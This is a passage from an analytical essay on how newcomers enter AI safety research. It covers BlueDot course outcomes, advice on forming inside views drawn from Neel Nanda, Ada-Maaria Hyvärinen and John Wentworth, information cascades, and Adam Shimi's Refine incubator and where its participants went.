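BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, that total includes its governance and biosecurity courses, so fewer have studied technical alignment. In 2025 BlueDot estimated that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates had high-impact jobs. It now puts the number working on making AI go well in the hundreds, probably because it is using a narrower definition.

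Completion has improved since March 2023, when an estimated 44% of participants attended the last learning session and 17% submitted a project. By March 2024 the figures were 74% and 36%, and in the round that began in June 2024 they were 67% and 50%. Jones compares the March 2024 figures with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses, but BlueDot selects its participants from applicants, while many online courses admit anyone.

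People often repeat that 37% of one cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety. The number comes from an analysis of BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, which received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They later searched for everyone online and sent a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were working on it roughly full-time. That is 36% of the people offered places, and it includes any of the original 18 still in the field.

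Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner, but this is based on their own answers. The other 20, about 6% of the cohort, had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. At roughly £440 a student, the round cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20, which is cheap if BlueDot is right about them.

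The analysis has no comparison group. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who did not get a place, especially those who narrowly missed one, to see how many entered the field without the course. Public interest in AI also grew enormously between early 2022 and January 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, so some people would have moved into safety work anyway. BlueDot also did not know who had attended or done the readings in 2022, so the 123 may include people who dropped out early. Many people who were offered a place later joined the field, but this is weak evidence that the course saved them time. The analysis does not cover which agendas they joined.

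### Whether everyone should take the same course

BlueDot Impact estimates that more than 100 local groups were teaching from its curricula by the end of 2023, so its choice of material also reaches people who never apply to its courses.

In March 2025 an organiser of AI safety groups in Hungary objected to the habit of answering every proposal for a new local course with "just send people to BlueDot". He admired BlueDot, but noted that it had recently accepted only 28% of applicants to its alignment course and had turned down several people who impressed him. The longer courses started only about every three months, so anyone who missed a deadline had to wait. He also thought that people learn a great deal by running a group and sometimes go on to found organisations, as BlueDot's founders had. A local course could reduce the delay for newcomers who are rejected or have to wait.

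A researcher replied in the comments that he recommended BlueDot's curriculum far more often than its live course, and that the curriculum had become the standard first reading. He argued that most of AI safety is not a local problem, so organisers would do better to fill gaps than to copy an existing course in another city. He also thought newcomers were most likely to take the subject seriously if they were introduced to it through the best course available. The organiser answered that people trust a group when a friend introduces them to it, but agreed that experienced professionals should probably go to BlueDot. Erwan agreed with much of the original post and said he would welcome a rival to BlueDot, because competition would make BlueDot better.

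They were mostly arguing about who should teach, and having more teachers doesn't necessarily lead to more accounts of the problem. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which began in November 2026, offers in-person meetings for 10 to 12 people but follows BlueDot's curriculum. MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, selects its own material. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers outer and inner alignment as separate topics, while BlueDot's current outline does not. Groups that write their own syllabus do more to protect the field from one editor's blind spots, though their members lose some of the benefit of a widely tested course.

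Taking introductory courses can also become a way to put off starting work in the field. *We do not live by course alone*, written by an adviser who has helped teach several AI safety courses, says that newcomers often ask him which one to take next. He often tells them to take none and "go do stuff instead". People who seek advice are likely to be more undecided than other newcomers, so his advising calls can't show how common this is.

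BlueDot gave similar advice in November 2026, in a post by Li-Lian Ang called "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". It tells entrants to choose a problem they want to solve and get going, instead of starting from the jobs that are open. This might protect them from drifting to wherever the vacancies are, but they still have to know which problems exist. Participants in Technical AI Safety spend about 25 hours on problems that BlueDot selected before they reach the last unit, which sets aside 1 hour 50 minutes for choosing a focus.

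## Being told to form an inside view: two newcomers' accounts

Someone who has finished an introductory course still has to decide whose account of the problem to act on. Experienced people often tell newcomers to form an inside view rather than trust somebody else's. Two people have described at length what happened when they tried. One went on to lead a research team, and the other returned to the question over about three years and still had no opinion at the end.

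### Neel Nanda's deadline

Nanda, whose overview of the field appeared in 2021, began to take AI safety seriously in the last year of his undergraduate degree. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), he recalls hearing that he should think for himself and not work on something just because smarter people cared about it. He took this as a duty to establish for certain whether AI safety was a real problem, work out which research directions were useful, and then join the best one. He also thought he had to do this all himself, because following other people's recommendations seemed low-status.

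He gave himself until graduation to form an inside view, since a permanent job on the wrong agenda would be a waste. But the experts contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong about something, and he was trying to do better than them within months. He found this paralysing. Exploring the field was unpleasant anyway, because he would have to learn new skills and choose between a PhD and a job in industry. He also had an easy alternative in quantitative finance, which he knew he would enjoy, and he almost gave up on AI safety.

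The talk slides *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, which closely match Nanda's account, list the mistaken beliefs behind this kind of stress. One is that a person cannot do anything before figuring everything out. Another is that there is "one true agenda" to find.

After graduating, Nanda realised that he could take a year out and still go into finance later. He did three internships in a row: theoretical safety work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, experiments on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked the researchers he met for their theory of change. One at OpenAI said that he had started without clear inside views and had formed them gradually by working among other researchers. At the end of the year Nanda had several offers, and he joined Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah,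 though he wasn't sure it was the best option. A few months later he was confident that he had chosen well, but he still deferred to other people on some points and had "big holes" in his understanding.

Nanda never settled the disagreements between researchers, but he found that he could start without doing so. His year out hardly delayed him, because he spent it doing research, so the main harms in his case were stress and the risk that the field would lose him altogether. He blames these largely on how he interpreted the advice, and describes himself as anxious and bad at dealing with uncertainty, so the same advice might not have troubled a less anxious student. But an organiser of a student group replied that they too had felt like an impostor for lacking inside views on the causes they prioritised.

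### Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's three years

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes herself on the Effective Altruism Forum as a volunteer and professional data scientist who is "confused about AI safety". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Hyvärinen asks whether they are right. That question is more basic than which agenda to join, so her experience is only indirect evidence about the choice between agendas.

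Hyvärinen was working as an AI developer when a member of her local group recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She borrowed it in 2019, gave up, and from then on said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Later she told herself that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk anyway. A podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours seemed to confirm this, because she took it to mean that the work required a PhD from a specific group at a top university. A computer science student she knew heard the same part of the episode and concluded that motivated people did not need a PhD. Hyvärinen then decided that other catastrophes, such as a deadly disease escaping from a laboratory, were more likely. She dropped this view when she noticed that she only found disasters plausible in fields she knew nothing about.

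In 2021 she decided to read until she understood why other people were worried. *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously, partly because Bostrom discusses copying the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She found Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* much more credible. When she asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, most said they had always thought the problem important and had started reading for that reason. She then took AGI Safety Fundamentals, which later became BlueDot's course, and looked for participants who had worked in machine learning before coming to AI safety. The three who replied all said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply.

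If a book could convince three people with her background but put her off, more reading was unlikely to make her agree with them. It might still have helped her form her own opinion, but by then she had started playing a role in discussions, which she calls "me but AI safety compatible". In that role she used the right slang, referred to things she had read and talked about what "we" should work on, and after each meeting she was relieved that nobody had noticed anything. New arguments changed what she said in the role but not her own intuitions. She was also afraid of finding out that AI risk didn't matter, because that would mean the movement she belonged to had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it.

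She concluded that the obstacles were social and emotional, and that she needed to talk to someone who would explain their own beliefs and listen to her messy views. Her friends had tended to send her links instead. She still had no coherent opinion on the risk.

Richard Ngo, who had designed the course, replied that he found neither book very persuasive. He suspected that Hyvärinen was unconvinced partly because she was unusually rigorous, and he corrected a passage in the syllabus that she had criticised for describing a simple system as deceiving its developers. He and another researcher then argued under her post about the main idea of Russell's book, which she had found believable. Russell proposes that an AI learn what people want by assisting them. Ngo thought this accounted for less than 5% of the conceptual work needed to solve alignment. The other researcher said that if he shared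 Russell's expectations about how AGI would arrive and had to choose an existing agenda, he would choose Russell's.

A third specialist told her that she didn't need a view on AI risk and could do useful work on something else. She thanked him for the permission but said she wasn't ready to give up.

Nanda's main method for learning what researchers think would probably have suited Hyvärinen. He asks someone why, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI, repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong, which makes it hard to pretend to understand. But the method requires access to researchers. Hyvärinen had hardly met anyone who worked on AI safety, while Nanda spent a year sitting beside people who did. That may explain why he got unstuck and she did not, but they differed in too many other ways to be sure.

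### Four reasons to have an inside view

Nanda thinks people give four reasons for forming inside views and should be clear about which of them they care about.

Nanda is fairly unconvinced that wanting true beliefs is a good reason to form an inside view. He can easily find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and he can average the opinions of several, as he is happy to do on biosecurity. In a later post he added that inside views tend to feel true much more often than they are true.

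A community may also benefit when its members think independently, because someone who is usually less reliable than the experts may still spot an error they all missed. Nanda accepts this but wouldn't give it more than 5% of his effort. A reader thought this was too low, and said the arguments for working on AGI safety had improved a great deal in two years because many more people had published their own. Nanda replied that the total benefit might be large but small per person who had tried. He guessed that a few people account for most of it, and that those most willing to stop trying are the least likely to be among those few.

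Motivation is the reason that matters most to Nanda, because he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He presents this as a fact about his own psychology, and other people may need less convincing.

The remaining reason is the quality of research. Researchers make many small decisions every day about what to try next and which odd results to follow up, and making them well requires a sense of what is going on. Nanda thinks a mentor's job is to provide this sense until the beginner has absorbed it. But he distinguishes this sense from a view on whether the agenda is worthwhile. Pure mathematicians need good taste to do good mathematics whether or not the result is useful, and an alignment researcher can do excellent work that has no effect on the risk.

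He ranks motivation first overall, research quality and "impact" tied for second, and community epistemics far behind. By "impact" he seems to mean having true beliefs about what helps, and he ranks this higher than his scepticism would suggest.

He recommends that people spend perhaps 10% of their time in the long run on strategy and inside views, and more than that early on, when choosing a career. He notes that a PhD takes several years to give someone an inside view of one narrow area, and he thinks the question of whether AGI is an existential risk is harder than most thesis topics. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused. He also thinks engineers, research assistants and operations staff can do great work without an inside view, by finding someone they trust and following that person's advice.

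### Ten researchers who disagree

To show why a researcher might commit to an agenda without being convinced it is the right one, Nanda imagines a world with ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who cannot tell which of them is right should give each a 10% chance. Nanda argues that this newcomer will still do better to pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and pursue their agenda, even if only one of the ten is correct.

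He does no calculation, and whether he is right depends on how output grows with time. Suppose the newcomer has T months, t months on the correct agenda produce output f(t), and work on the other nine agendas produces nothing of value. Someone who divides the time evenly will spend T/10 months on the correct agenda and produce f(T/10). Someone who commits to one agenda has a 10% chance of producing f(T), so their expected output is 0.1 f(T).

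If output is proportional to time, splitting time between agendas and committing to one are equally good. If the first few months on an agenda are the most productive, splitting is better. Committing is better only if working on one agenda for the full period produces more than ten times as much as working on it for a tenth of that period.

Returns do increase if each agenda takes time to learn. Suppose that learning one takes c months and that every month after that produces one unit of output, so that f(t) = t − c. As illustrative values, let the total time T be 24 months and c be 2. A newcomer who splits the time among all ten agendas has 2.4 months for each, spends 2 of them learning, and gets an output of 0.4. One who commits to a single agenda has a 10% chance of 22 units, or 2.2 in expectation. Splitting the time between two agendas gives 2.0 in expectation, so hedging a little reduces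 expected output only slightly, while trying to cover all ten loses most of it.

A committed newcomer still has a 90% chance of producing nothing useful. That is a large risk for one person, but the field can avoid it. If ten newcomers each commit to a different agenda, the correct one is certain to receive 22 units of work. If all ten commit to a single agenda chosen at random, the expected total is still 22, but there is a 90% chance that all ten waste two years. So Nanda's argument works best for the field if newcomers spread out.

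So far the newcomer has made no effort to find out which researcher is right. Suppose they first spend six months comparing agendas. That leaves 18 months, 2 of which they need for learning, so a correct choice produces 16 units instead of 22. The comparison is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of choosing correctly from 10% to above 13.75%, because 16 times that chance must exceed the 2.2 units they could expect without it.

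| Months spent comparing | Output if the choice is correct | Chance of a correct choice needed to match a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10% |
| 1 | 21 | 10.5% |
| 2.4 (a tenth of the total) | 19.6 | 11.2% |
| 6 | 16 | 13.75% |
| 12 | 10 | 22% |
| 18 | 4 | 55% |

Six months of reading would be worthwhile if it let the newcomer correctly rule out three of the ten agendas, because a random choice among the other seven has a 14.3% chance of success. Over a ten-year career, a rise to just over 10.5% would be enough. These are low requirements, and they favour more exploration than someone might expect from Nanda's example. But six months of reading may still not be enough. Researchers with years of experience still disagree about which agendas are promising, and a beginner who reads all ten agendas could end up better informed but no more likely to choose correctly.

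The table also assumes that nobody learns about an agenda's value by working on it. Suppose instead that six months on a randomly chosen agenda showed for certain whether it was the correct one, and that the newcomer could then switch once. The expected output would be 3.8, with 2.2 from being right the first time and 1.6 from being right the second. To match that, six months of reading would have to raise the chance of a correct choice to almost 24%. Working on a real agenda takes longer than six months to show whether it is correct, if it ever does. How much a researcher can learn from doing the work is central to the best argument for inside views.

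### Wentworth's argument from feedback

*Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (Wentworth, 2023) compares two kinds of machine learning researcher. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has an idea of the key questions and the obstacles to answering them. The median person in machine learning, according to Wentworth, installs some libraries, adjusts a model and sees what happens. Such people often feel like impostors, and Wentworth thinks they are usually right. He describes them as LARPing, or acting out a role as in a live-action role-playing game.

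He doesn't claim that all of Bengio's ideas are correct. He argues that even a wrong model is useful, because a researcher can test it and apply what they learn to new cases. He imagines two people in a dark room. One bumps into things and remembers each spot. The other feels a flat surface, guesses that it is a wall, and avoids bumping into it further along.

Wentworth gave a more technical example when a reader asked for his evidence. Suppose a network is training badly. One researcher thinks training is stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, although a better solution exists elsewhere. This leaves little to try except starting again from another point. Another thinks training is moving slowly along the bottom of a long, narrow valley and overshooting from side to side with every step. This researcher can measure how sharply the valley curves, look for steps that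 go back and forth, and try a training method designed for such shapes. The results should all agree, and if they don't, the researcher will have to rethink several other beliefs.

People without any such model can still make progress. Wentworth's grandfather did well as an estate agent without knowing why customers came to him. He had met many of them through town events and politics, and when he withdrew from these in old age, business slowed and he couldn't explain why. While his methods worked, sales were all the feedback he needed. Wentworth thinks people who don't know what they are doing can account for most of a field's progress if it has good feedback and plenty of easy discoveries left. If either is missing, this becomes much less likely.

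This is a strong case for forming inside views in alignment. Nobody can check whether an agenda prevents an AI takeover the way an estate agent can check whether a house has sold. A researcher can test whether a technique works on a current model, but only an argument connects that result to the danger, and someone without an inside view has to take that argument from somebody else. Deferring to experts is also less safe when their claims are this hard to check. Nanda himself says that before deferring to people, one should ask whether they would know if they were wrong, which is why he trusts mathematicians about algebra more than philosophers about morality.

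In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Thomas Kwa objected that many papers at a leading machine learning conference seemed to rest on deep models. He suggested that researchers may have models but trust experiments more, with good reason. As an example, he compared two methods for keeping a system from changing too much in one training step, and said the one with the weaker mathematical justification works better. Wentworth replied that he expected 10% to 20% of researchers to have deep models, and that his claim was about the median researcher. He added that someone guessing at random would have invented neither method, because they would never have worked out that large steps were the problem.

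Another commenter thought the same thing had happened in alignment, where training on human feedback had achieved more than MIRI's work on a principled theory of agents. Kwa disagreed, because most of the safety researchers he knew had actual models of why that kind of training would eventually stop working. They were disputing whether success means making current systems more useful or restraining much more capable ones.

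A reader called Steven objected that understanding things in detail takes time. When a program crashes, a programmer with a deadline may do better to have it try again than to find the exact cause, and nobody can understand more than a few subjects deeply at once. This is a fair objection to having models of everything, but it is compatible with Wentworth's purpose if alignment researchers choose alignment as one of those few subjects. Miko Planas asked how people can gain experience with a problem that is very important and allows few failures, which is how many researchers see alignment. That is harder to answer, because Wentworth expects people to form their models mostly through practice.

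He bases his description of the median researcher on years of conversations, course outlines and CVs, and calls it a general impression. Tao Lin pointed out that the median depends on which researchers are counted, and thought that most capabilities researchers at the leading laboratories understood deep learning about as well as Bengio. But the argument about feedback doesn't depend on the exact share of researchers who are bluffing.

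### When everyone defers

Nanda gives an example of how deference can mislead a whole community, in which he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has some doubts about Alice's judgement, but he sees that she and Nanda both believe in the work, so he joins in with more conviction. Charlie then sees three people who believe in it. This is an information cascade, in which people treat one another's choices as evidence without noticing that the choices have a common origin.

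Confidence can grow without new evidence when people count each other's beliefs. Suppose everyone starts out undecided, at 50%, and treats each believer as independent evidence that doubles the odds. Nanda, who sees only Alice, reaches 67%. Bob sees two believers and reaches 80%, and Charlie sees three and reaches 89%. Only Alice has examined the question, so the other three should all have stopped at 67%.

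Cascades weaken Nanda's case against forming inside views as a way to reach true beliefs. He thinks he can reach them by averaging the opinions of several smart people, but an average is only more reliable than a single opinion if people formed their opinions at least partly on their own. If Alice, Bob and Charlie are among the experts, he is mostly counting Alice's opinion three times. His method only works if some people do the independent thinking that he ranks last.

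A member of Hyvärinen's group told her that they now took AI risk less seriously, because she knew about AI and did not seem to think it was important. She had no settled view at the time. Realising that people were listening to what she calls her hesitant rambling was one of the reasons she decided to read up on the subject.

Larger cascades are difficult to detect. Sam Clarke, discussing a survey about whom people defer to, suspected that some of the less prominent people named were themselves deferring to the prominent ones, which would mean there was more deference than the results showed. He was also surprised by how many people reported an inside view. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. Cascades would spread easily there, although a shared opinion could equally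 come from good arguments that everybody has read.

Nanda protects himself by keeping his inside view separate from his all-things-considered view, and he tries to tell others which one he is giving them. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, similarly recommends keeping track of which steps in an argument one has taken on faith. Charlie could then tell Bob that his own confidence came entirely from how many people held the view.

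Telling everyone to form an inside view can make cascades worse. Hyvärinen says that newcomers feel pressure to think critically for themselves and then arrive at roughly the usual conclusions. A facilitator who doesn't know them well can't tell performed scepticism from real confusion. If ten participants repeat a mentor's opinion and call it their own, sincerely or not, an observer will count ten independent judgements, rather than the one they would have counted if the participants had said they were deferring to the mentor.

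### A dispute about timing

Neither Nanda nor Wentworth wants newcomers to finish forming a view before they start work. Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to treat learning as their main job. He says this often means doing the ordinary work of the field while noticing what works, investigating failures until they understand them, and occasionally planning backwards from a large goal. He expects this to produce some models after a few years. Nanda likewise says that people form inside views by doing things, and warns them not to hide away and think. Wentworth also wants beginners to admit openly that they are still building their models, which would have spared Hyvärinen her performance and Nanda some of his shame about deferring.

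How much thinking to do beforehand depends partly on temperament. One researcher told Nanda he had formed his inside views more or less by locking himself in his room for months, with some reading and conversations with fellow students. Nanda said this was very different from what worked for him and that his advice might not generalise. Another reader suggested that anyone planning a career in the field should first spend a few dozen hours trying to form a view. In the illustrative calculation, a week of this would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct choice from just 10% to 10.1%. Even people who intend to defer will need some of that time. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* considers simply adopting an average of expert forecasts, and concludes that deferring well takes serious thought about the subject itself.

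People disagree about whether early deference does lasting harm. Nanda prioritised absorbing as many of Olah's ways of thinking as he could, and he treats most career decisions as reversible. By contrast, a commenter on *Dangers of deference* advises people who hope to do frontier research to be especially wary of deferring on the subject they plan to specialise in, because they may pick up habits of thought that are hard to override and miss a flaw in the whole approach. A newcomer can try to combine these approaches by learning a mentor's agenda while keeping a separate record of their own doubts, much as the MATS training programme asks its fellows to defend a plan of their own. But if the habits are as strong as the commenter fears, the doubts may fade before the newcomer acts on them.

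Nanda's later career fits either view. He moved to Google DeepMind and, as he told 80,000 Hours, ended up running its interpretability team more or less by accident when the previous leader stepped down. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models and saw it as one useful tool among many. He was still working on it, perhaps because it had been a good choice, or perhaps because switching to something else had become hard after several years.

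## Refine: asking newcomers for agendas of their own

Nanda and Wentworth both expect newcomers to form a view gradually, while working on something that already exists. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London alignment company Conjecture, tried something more ambitious by bringing five people together for three months, on a stipend, to develop their own research agendas. He called the programme Refine and described it as an incubator, after Y Combinator, which helps people start technology companies.

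In Nanda's example of ten researchers, one is right. Shimi doubted that any existing approach would solve alignment in full, so choosing well among them would not be enough. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that many more people had to attack the problem from different angles. He appealed to the history of science, where important discoveries in poorly understood areas often came from scraps of evidence from many approaches rather than from a lone genius. He expected most approaches to alignment to be "productive mistakes", which fail as solutions but leave something to build on. The Leyden jar, which came out of a poor theory of electricity, would be an example.

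He thought new angles were most likely to come from conceptual alignment researchers, who work on what the problem is and how to frame it, mainly through argument and mathematics. He saw several reasons why there were so few of them. Most training relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' assumptions about the problem, then found it hard to see it any other way. He also thought AGI Safety Fundamentals was strongly influenced by Richard Ngo's assumptions.

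Shimi also thought that candidates wrongly believed they had to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He replied that the field had "more breadth than depth", so a few key ideas mattered more than complete coverage, and that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics. If he was right, some newcomers spend months on preparation they don't need. Those who started on their own got almost no feedback, because they usually knew nobody to ask and the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers.

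### Ten weeks of proposing and criticising ideas

Refine deliberately introduced its participants to the field's disagreements, which most newcomers come across by chance. Before the programme began, participants had a reading group on five posts that gave different accounts of alignment. Andrew Critch wrote about failures involving many AI systems, and Wentworth explained why anyone would work on agent foundations. Evan Hubinger asked how people could become confident that a machine learning system is safe. Paul Christiano described his research method, and Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its alignment does not.

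Participants spent the first two weeks learning tools for thinking. They studied the history and philosophy of science, including how fields make progress, and then how anyone can come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they repeated one exercise. A participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, its failings and what was interesting about how it failed. If the discussion raised questions worth pursuing, the participant worked on those next. Otherwise, they wrote up the idea and started on another. Paul Bricman, for example, published what he calls a "living collection of proposals" he was exploring at Refine.

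Shimi mentored all five participants, whereas MATS matched each newcomer with a mentor who already had an agenda. He hoped that a generalist who could see merits and faults in almost any approach would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist. He also worried that constant judgement would wear people down, so he planned to evaluate participants when selecting them and again after the programme, and to concentrate on helping them in between. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Wentworth, agreed to look at the work of at least some participants at the end.

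Refine let participants put off making their ideas easy to follow. According to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, written partway through, the programme was mostly pushing them to generate and revise ideas, and would focus much more on legibility in October, its last month. Someone who must quickly produce work that outsiders can assess has a reason to pick an agenda where that is easy. Refine removed some of that pressure for a while, but the pressure probably came back at the end, when participants needed grants or jobs.

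One participant wrote in a post called *Refine* that it helped to write short notes instead of full posts, leave drafts for a while, lower expectations and be around people who were keen to read the results. The participant had found such people at Conjecture's office but at home was the only person interested in alignment. This fits Shimi's view that isolated newcomers lack feedback.

According to Conjecture, only one of the five was relatively new to the field. Two were already deeply involved in it, and two had thought about alignment a lot on their own.

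### None out of five

Shimi published *What I Learned Running Refine* in November 2022, a few weeks after the programme ended. He reports that two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow), and the last felt a need for more training before working directly on alignment. Shimi had wanted people with radically different agendas, so he scored the programme 0 out of 5.

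He was still happy with much of what had happened. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, roughly five each, and he found some of them exciting. They became more productive and met many researchers. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But they had to guess how those three months would otherwise have gone, and they were answering the people who had just hosted them, so their answers are better evidence that they enjoyed the programme than that it helped them progress faster.

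Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep model of the problem by the end. This praise is more interesting because it came from outside the programme, but some participants had worked in alignment before and may have arrived with much of that understanding. Shimi acknowledged this and added that other researchers had given negative feedback. He gave more weight to the praise because he considers the field negative by default.

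A score of 0 out of 5 is consistent with a wide range of success rates. If each participant independently had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda in three months, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. If the chance were 45%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a programme like Refine succeeding with half its participants, but it does little to distinguish a 10% success rate from zero.

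Even a 10% success rate might justify the expense. Refine offered a stipend of about $3,000 a month, so at that rate each new agenda would cost around $90,000 in stipends, plus travel, housing and staff. But organisers would need 29 participants, or six groups of Refine's size, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Shimi ran one group and had no plans for another.

### What Shimi thought went wrong

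Shimi blamed the result on a failure to optimise for the target, starting with who applied. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community interested in reasoning well, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He saw no chance that this would attract a linguist or a sociologist. The group did have some variety, with a mix of nationalities unusual for the field (four people from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia) and one member who had spent more than a decade in the oil industry. PIBBSS, a programme that recruits researchers from other disciplines, had a more diverse group, but Shimi noted that even it had trouble with the social sciences.

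He also thought he should have selected more strongly for independence. Someone doing conceptual research alone right after a short programme has to want to start immediately, cope with the emotional and financial strain, generate ideas, and change course after mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

Finally, he criticized his own teaching. He had mostly discussed two of his own ideas and given feedback on proposals. He now thought participants should have started with a broad tour of the state of the art, found as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment, and stated explicitly how their work was supposed to help. He thought they eventually learned a deep model, but too late. Until then, he had to spend much of his effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment before he could help improve them.

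Shimi had set up Refine to spare newcomers the burden of the literature and the influence of a mentor's assumptions, but he ended up wanting more of the literature at the start. The two positions are compatible, since a tour of many agendas is much shorter than a full reading list and less likely to tie a newcomer to any one agenda. He had first planned to spend a month on the different approaches and their assumptions, but the final schedule had only two weeks of introductory study, half of it on science in general. He may also have underestimated how much a generalist's own assumptions would influence participants. They had no specialist's agenda to absorb, but they spent a good deal of time on Shimi's ideas.

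Shimi's diagnosis suggests that some delay is unavoidable, because newcomers have to learn what others think even if they mean to disagree with all of them. But he did not test this. All five newcomers had the same mentor, conflicting readings and three months, and there was no similar group working from a single account of the problem to compare them with. The field's disagreement may have held them back, but so may the way Shimi selected them, the teaching, or the programme being so short.

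### Whether new agendas were the right target

By November, Shimi also doubted that he should have been trying to create new agendas. Nobody had worked out what would solve alignment or what kind of person could solve it. By training people to find new directions, he was leaving those questions to the next generation. He thought this could make sense if he had no ideas of his own, or if powerful AI was far enough away for the benefits of training people to compound. But he led a team at Conjecture that studied why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties, and he considered that work more neglected than training. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost anyone he knew who did it.

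Other programmes had also made Refine less necessary. When he conceived it, he knew of no programme that spent much time on conceptual alignment and that people outside America could attend in person. MATS and PIBBSS now offered this, and he had shared his ideas about productive mistakes and the history of science with the organisers of MATS. The main thing he did not expect MATS to do was recruit people with very different backgrounds, which Refine had not managed either.

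Part of the original argument survives Shimi's change of mind. If no existing approach is sufficient, the field still needs new ones, and Shimi was betting that his own research could supply one. He had concluded that he could do more by looking for an answer himself than by training others to look, but that does not rule out someone else running a better version of Refine.

In a discussion of the field's hiring needs in May 2024, a researcher who had talked to Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than he did. This researcher expected very few participants to find a genuinely new direction, even if an organiser did everything right, and thought that success would usually mean a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own research ideas would count as successes, for a score of at least 2 out of 5.

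Another researcher in the discussion wanted to judge participants by whether established thinkers believed the participants were well on the way to promising directions. Signs of this would be resourcefulness, an ability to produce ideas and discard bad ones, and a willingness to face the hard parts of the problem. This test is more realistic for a short programme, but it leaves the decision to people who already have agendas and may be slow to recognise a good idea that contradicts their own.

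Both thought three months was too short. The second researcher estimated that getting started on a conceptual direction takes ten times as long, or two and a half years. The first agreed but saw a risk that a long programme can hold back people who would have done better elsewhere. An organiser of MATS who also distributes grants offered to consider funding a new Refine. He was less sure about just giving promising young people a stipend for one to three years, since they might lack mentors and a useful way to tell whether they were making progress.

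### Where the participants went

The participants' later careers support the complaint that Shimi counted too early, although he did not say which participant had which result. By spring 2023, about six months after Refine ended, Tamsin Leake had founded a non-profit to work on agent foundations. Its main agenda, according to Leake's *Orthogonal*, is QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals).

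QACI is an attempt to give an AI a goal without first writing down what people value. The AI sends a person a file of random text, and the person thinks about it for a day and sends back an answer. The AI then works out what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a mathematical description of human values. It can imagine giving that answer to the same person for another day's work, repeating this until the person declares the description finished. The AI's goal is to act on the final version. Because the real exchange takes place before the AI begins pursuing any goal, the AI should not be able to manipulate the person into giving an easier answer.

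Orthogonal's agenda is radically new only by some comparisons. Its method, QACI, is unusual, but it was inspired by an earlier proposal for inferring a user's goals mathematically, and Leake largely shares MIRI's model of the risk from AI. The agenda was also far from the most legible work in the field, since an outsider would struggle to check whether QACI was making progress. This is some evidence that a drift towards legible agendas isn't inevitable, though Refine had set out to find people who liked conceptual work.

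Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel joined an agenda that the mathematician Daniel Murfet had begun. *Announcing Timaeus* (2023) lists Gietelink Oldenziel as responsible for strategy and outreach at Timaeus, the research organisation pursuing that agenda. In 2025 he also announced an alignment conference and an event on agent foundations. Bricman went on to a project that tries to define philosophical notions, starting with truth, in ways that suit current AI systems. Linda Linsefors has been an organiser of AI Safety Camp, another programme for people entering the field. Linsefors notes that it has run every year since 2017, so it was well established before Refine began.

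Chin Ze Shen, who wrote the newcomer's guide as zeshen, was the participant from the oil industry. He had worked as a reservoir engineer, the kind of outside experience Refine wanted. There he looked for connections between AI safety and the safety of engineered systems, and he went on to use his experience in governance. In its profile *Chin Ze Shen*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes him as a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, where he turns research into text for technical standards that support laws such as the EU's AI Act.

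## MATS: learning a mentor's agenda while defending your own plan

Newcomers to MATS begin on a mentor's agenda, whereas Refine's participants had to produce their own ideas from the start. The programme started in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Each participant, called a fellow, joins a stream, in which one or more mentors and their fellows work on a shared agenda.

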